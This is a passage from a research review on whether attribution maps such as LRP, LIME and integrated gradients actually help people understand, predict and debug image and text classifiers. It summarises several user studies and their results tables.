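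They also found that the methods with the best deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. AttnLRP's success in deletion tests is therefore not evidence that people will learn more from its maps.

### Predicting a text classifier

The results for text are weaker. Hase and Bansal had students predict whether a recurrent network would classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using a set balanced so that guessing the true label would not help. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered versions of the input, gave the students five words with weights. This raised their accuracy from about 63% by 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error of 9.6 points. On tabular data about people's incomes, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points, with a margin of 8.8. The study found no evidence that LIME helps with text, but it was too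 small to rule out a useful effect.

One example shows why the students' task was difficult. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when three words were changed. The five words in LIME's explanation all had weights below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91 in favour of "positive", so nothing in the explanation indicated that those changes would matter.

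In Hase and Bansal's study, students gave LIME the highest average rating on text, 4.8 out of 7, when asked whether each explanation showed why the system made its decision. Across methods, the study found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions of the system's output, so someone who feels a map has explained a model may be no better at predicting what it will do.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* gave people more to work with. Its classifiers separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task in which people are right only about 60% of the time and so have few firm expectations. Participants guessed the output for a review, then had three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier changed its mind, while keeping the reviewer's experience of the hotel the same. In practice rounds they could watch the prediction and the highlighting change as they typed.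 In test rounds the highlighting was gone. These are the results for BERT:

| Shown in practice rounds | Outputs guessed | Predictions changed in practice | Predictions changed in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
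| The same weights and a list of 40 typical words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped them change predictions while they could see the highlighting, but most of the advantage disappeared without it. The list of typical words had a lasting effect. It came from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT, so it described BERT's general behavior instead of a single prediction. Readers apparently don't form such a general description from a series of local maps, at least not within a 90-minute session.

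### LRP maps of text classifiers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, did show people LRP's results on text. Their classifiers were convolutional networks, which look for short word patterns. In all, 367 online workers judged product reviews and 121 graduates and students judged scientific abstracts, with three tasks:

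- to choose the better of two classifiers from the words that each relied on;
- to guess a classifier's output from its three highest-scoring words or phrases;
- to guess the true class of a text about which the classifier was unsure, from the evidence for and against its prediction.

A confident answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and an unsure answer scored 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong. Each cell shows the average score for reviews, then for abstracts.

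| Evidence shown | Better classifier | Classifier's output | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 0.02, −0.12 | 0.12, 0.29 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| LRP, single words | 0.00, −0.03 | 0.13, 0.26 | −0.02, −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.44 | 0.08, 0.17 |
| LIME, single words | −0.02, 0.03 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.02, −0.02 |

Single words chosen by LRP were about as informative as random phrases. Phrases chosen by LRP worked better, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend always showing LRP's top words in context. Even so, for one lukewarm review classified as positive, LRP's evidence for that label included "not what I wanted", which most readers would take as evidence against it.

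LIME's large lead in the middle column is hard to interpret. When the classifier was wrong about a review, the words LIME picked still led people to the classifier's answer (0.64), while the words LRP picked did not (−0.01). LIME's words were more convincing, but a classifier can go wrong because of words that no person would find convincing, and a faithful method should then show those words. The same doubt applies to *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024), which also has workers guess a label from the top words.

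In the last task, people sometimes did well by ignoring what the scores meant, so the attribution map helped them without making the classifier easier to understand. For example, one classifier favoured physics for a computer science abstract, and LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients". The participant recognised this as a computer science term and confidently chose the right field.

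### How readers see the colours

People can also misjudge the scores themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people sentences from reviews, with the words in random shades of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been "to the model". If people read the map as intended, only the shade should have affected their ratings.

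The shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, but they also rose with a word's length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in long sentences and higher for words with strong positive or negative associations. A study of 25 German speakers confirmed the effect of word length, as did one of 60 people who saw integrated gradients instead of random scores. The other effects were less consistent.

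Bar charts above the words removed the effect of length, but not most of the other effects. Schuff and colleagues also tried adjusting the shades to cancel the expected errors. This stopped ratings from drifting upwards during the session, but introduced a new distortion related to word length.

Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to readers. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up study with 100 participants, in which one group saw random shades and the other saw SHAP scores. With random shades, a moderately shaded "York" seemed more important after a darker "New", because the two form a phrase. A darker neighbour that was not part of the same phrase made a word seem less important. Neighbours also distorted the ratings in the SHAP group, but in a different pattern.

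These distortions are unlikely to make a reader overlook a dark red "keys" among pale words. They matter more when two words have similar scores, or when a model splits a long word into several tokens with different shades. Schuff and colleagues used only shades of red, so their results do not cover the two-colour maps that usually show LRP's positive and negative relevance.

### Finding faults

The best-known success claimed for LRP is the discovery that an image classifier recognised horses by a line of text naming the picture's source. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that much of the relevance for "horse" lay on this tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse,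 and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

This is strong evidence about the classifier, mainly because of the edits, but weaker evidence about how useful maps are to people. The people who noticed the tag were experts in LRP, and a single success does not show how many faults they missed or how many suspicious maps revealed no fault.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use attribution maps to find faulty classifiers. The 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures with a classifier's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. With maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 respectively for a sound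 classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants who saw the second classifier said the map did not mark what they had expected, but some still recommended it.

Ratings were lowest, at 1, 2 and 1, for a classifier trained on wrong labels, but people mostly based those ratings on its visibly wrong predictions. The study compared faulty classifiers with a sound one but didn't compare people who saw maps with people who didn't, so it can't show how much the maps contributed. LRP appeared only in the computational part of the study, where its maps marked the misleading background, as did those of most of the other methods.

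The later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a group that saw no explanations. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only some were told that the classifier might rely on a misleading signal. The table gives median ratings on the same scale. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies in advance.

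| Shown | Sound, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad maps made people more doubtful about the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it. Their median ratings were 4 for the sound classifier and 3 for the faulty one, with or without a warning. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty one.

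Attribution maps can also wrongly suggest that a classifier relies on a particular signal. The researchers took pictures containing a planted tag and scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For pictures of dogs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so either map could have seemed to confirm a suspicion that it did. When the misleading signal was a blurred background, no method revealed it reliably.

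*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason to think that some methods can detect unknown signals. However, it proposes a computed measure of how well explanations separate faulty from sound models, and a person may miss a difference that a program can detect.

### What readers add to a faithful map

Even when a map is faithful and the reader sees every shade correctly, it contains only one score per word, and the reader has to work out why the model used that word. Schuff and colleagues argue that people use their own reasoning to do this, as though another person had marked the text. People mark text for different purposes, such as summarising it, pointing out evidence or flagging something surprising, and readers guess at the purpose.

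Comments in their study show this happening. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important, though they acknowledged that the system had coloured it. The higher ratings for emotionally charged words also suggest that people who were asked what mattered to the model answered partly with what would have mattered to them. Likewise, an English speaker who sees "keys" in red will explain it by the rule of agreement, whether or not the model follows that rule.

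People also infer such explanations from attribution maps of images. One LRP map from Alqaraawi and colleagues marks the rails under a train, which suggests that the network recognises trains by their rails. In another image, the network wrongly detected a train, and the map marks edges that resemble rails. Viewers call this feature "rails", but the network may be responding to a pattern of lines that people have no name for.

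Explanations can also make people trust a system more without good reason. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a study by Lai and Tan in which highlighted words raised people's trust in a classifier's predictions even when the words were chosen at random. For language models, the best recent evidence concerns written explanations rather than maps. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. People relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it added supporting details. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its details contradicted each other.

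None of these experiments showed people LRP maps of a language model. The team that used AttnLRP to investigate mistakes by Qwen3 models came closest, but it had no comparison group of annotators working without maps. It is therefore uncertain how far the findings on image and text classifiers apply to experts who study language models. Experts know more about what a score means, but they also have more elaborate theories that can influence how they read a map.

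### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Many researchers would reply that a map is meant only to show them where to look, and that they then need an experiment to confirm what they find. For example, the source tag and Hao's discovery of an LSTM's preference for "like" over "likes" both began with a map that pointed to something the researchers had not been looking for, which they then confirmed by changing the inputs.

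*Explain, Edit, and Understand* provides some controlled evidence for this view. In its practice rounds, where each edit tested how BERT responded, people who saw integrated gradients changed 23.6% of BERT's predictions, compared with 15.0% for people who saw no explanation. They concentrated on the highlighted words, and those edits reduced BERT's confidence more than their other edits did. People who saw LIME explanations focused on the highlighted words just as strongly, but this did not help them, so the benefit depends on whether the scores identify the right words.

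*FIND* (2020) used LRP to let people repair text classifiers. LRP selects the words and phrases that matter most to each learned feature of a network, and people see them as a word cloud. They decide which class the words belong to, and can switch off a feature if its words are unrelated to the class it supports. Retraining the final layer and measuring its accuracy then shows whether their judgement was sound. The participants improved classifiers that had learned from biased data. They judged what a feature responds to across many texts, so the word clouds are closer to the list of typical words that helped people with BERT than to a map of one prediction.

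The evidence for this use of maps is strongest when the fault has a visible location and the user can edit the input. It does not cover faults without a location, such as the blurred background, or users who only see the map. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a particular signal to compute maps for inputs that contain it, and for the class it is thought to favour. Their maps often marked a tag that the classifier ignored, so removing the signal and running the model again is a useful further check.
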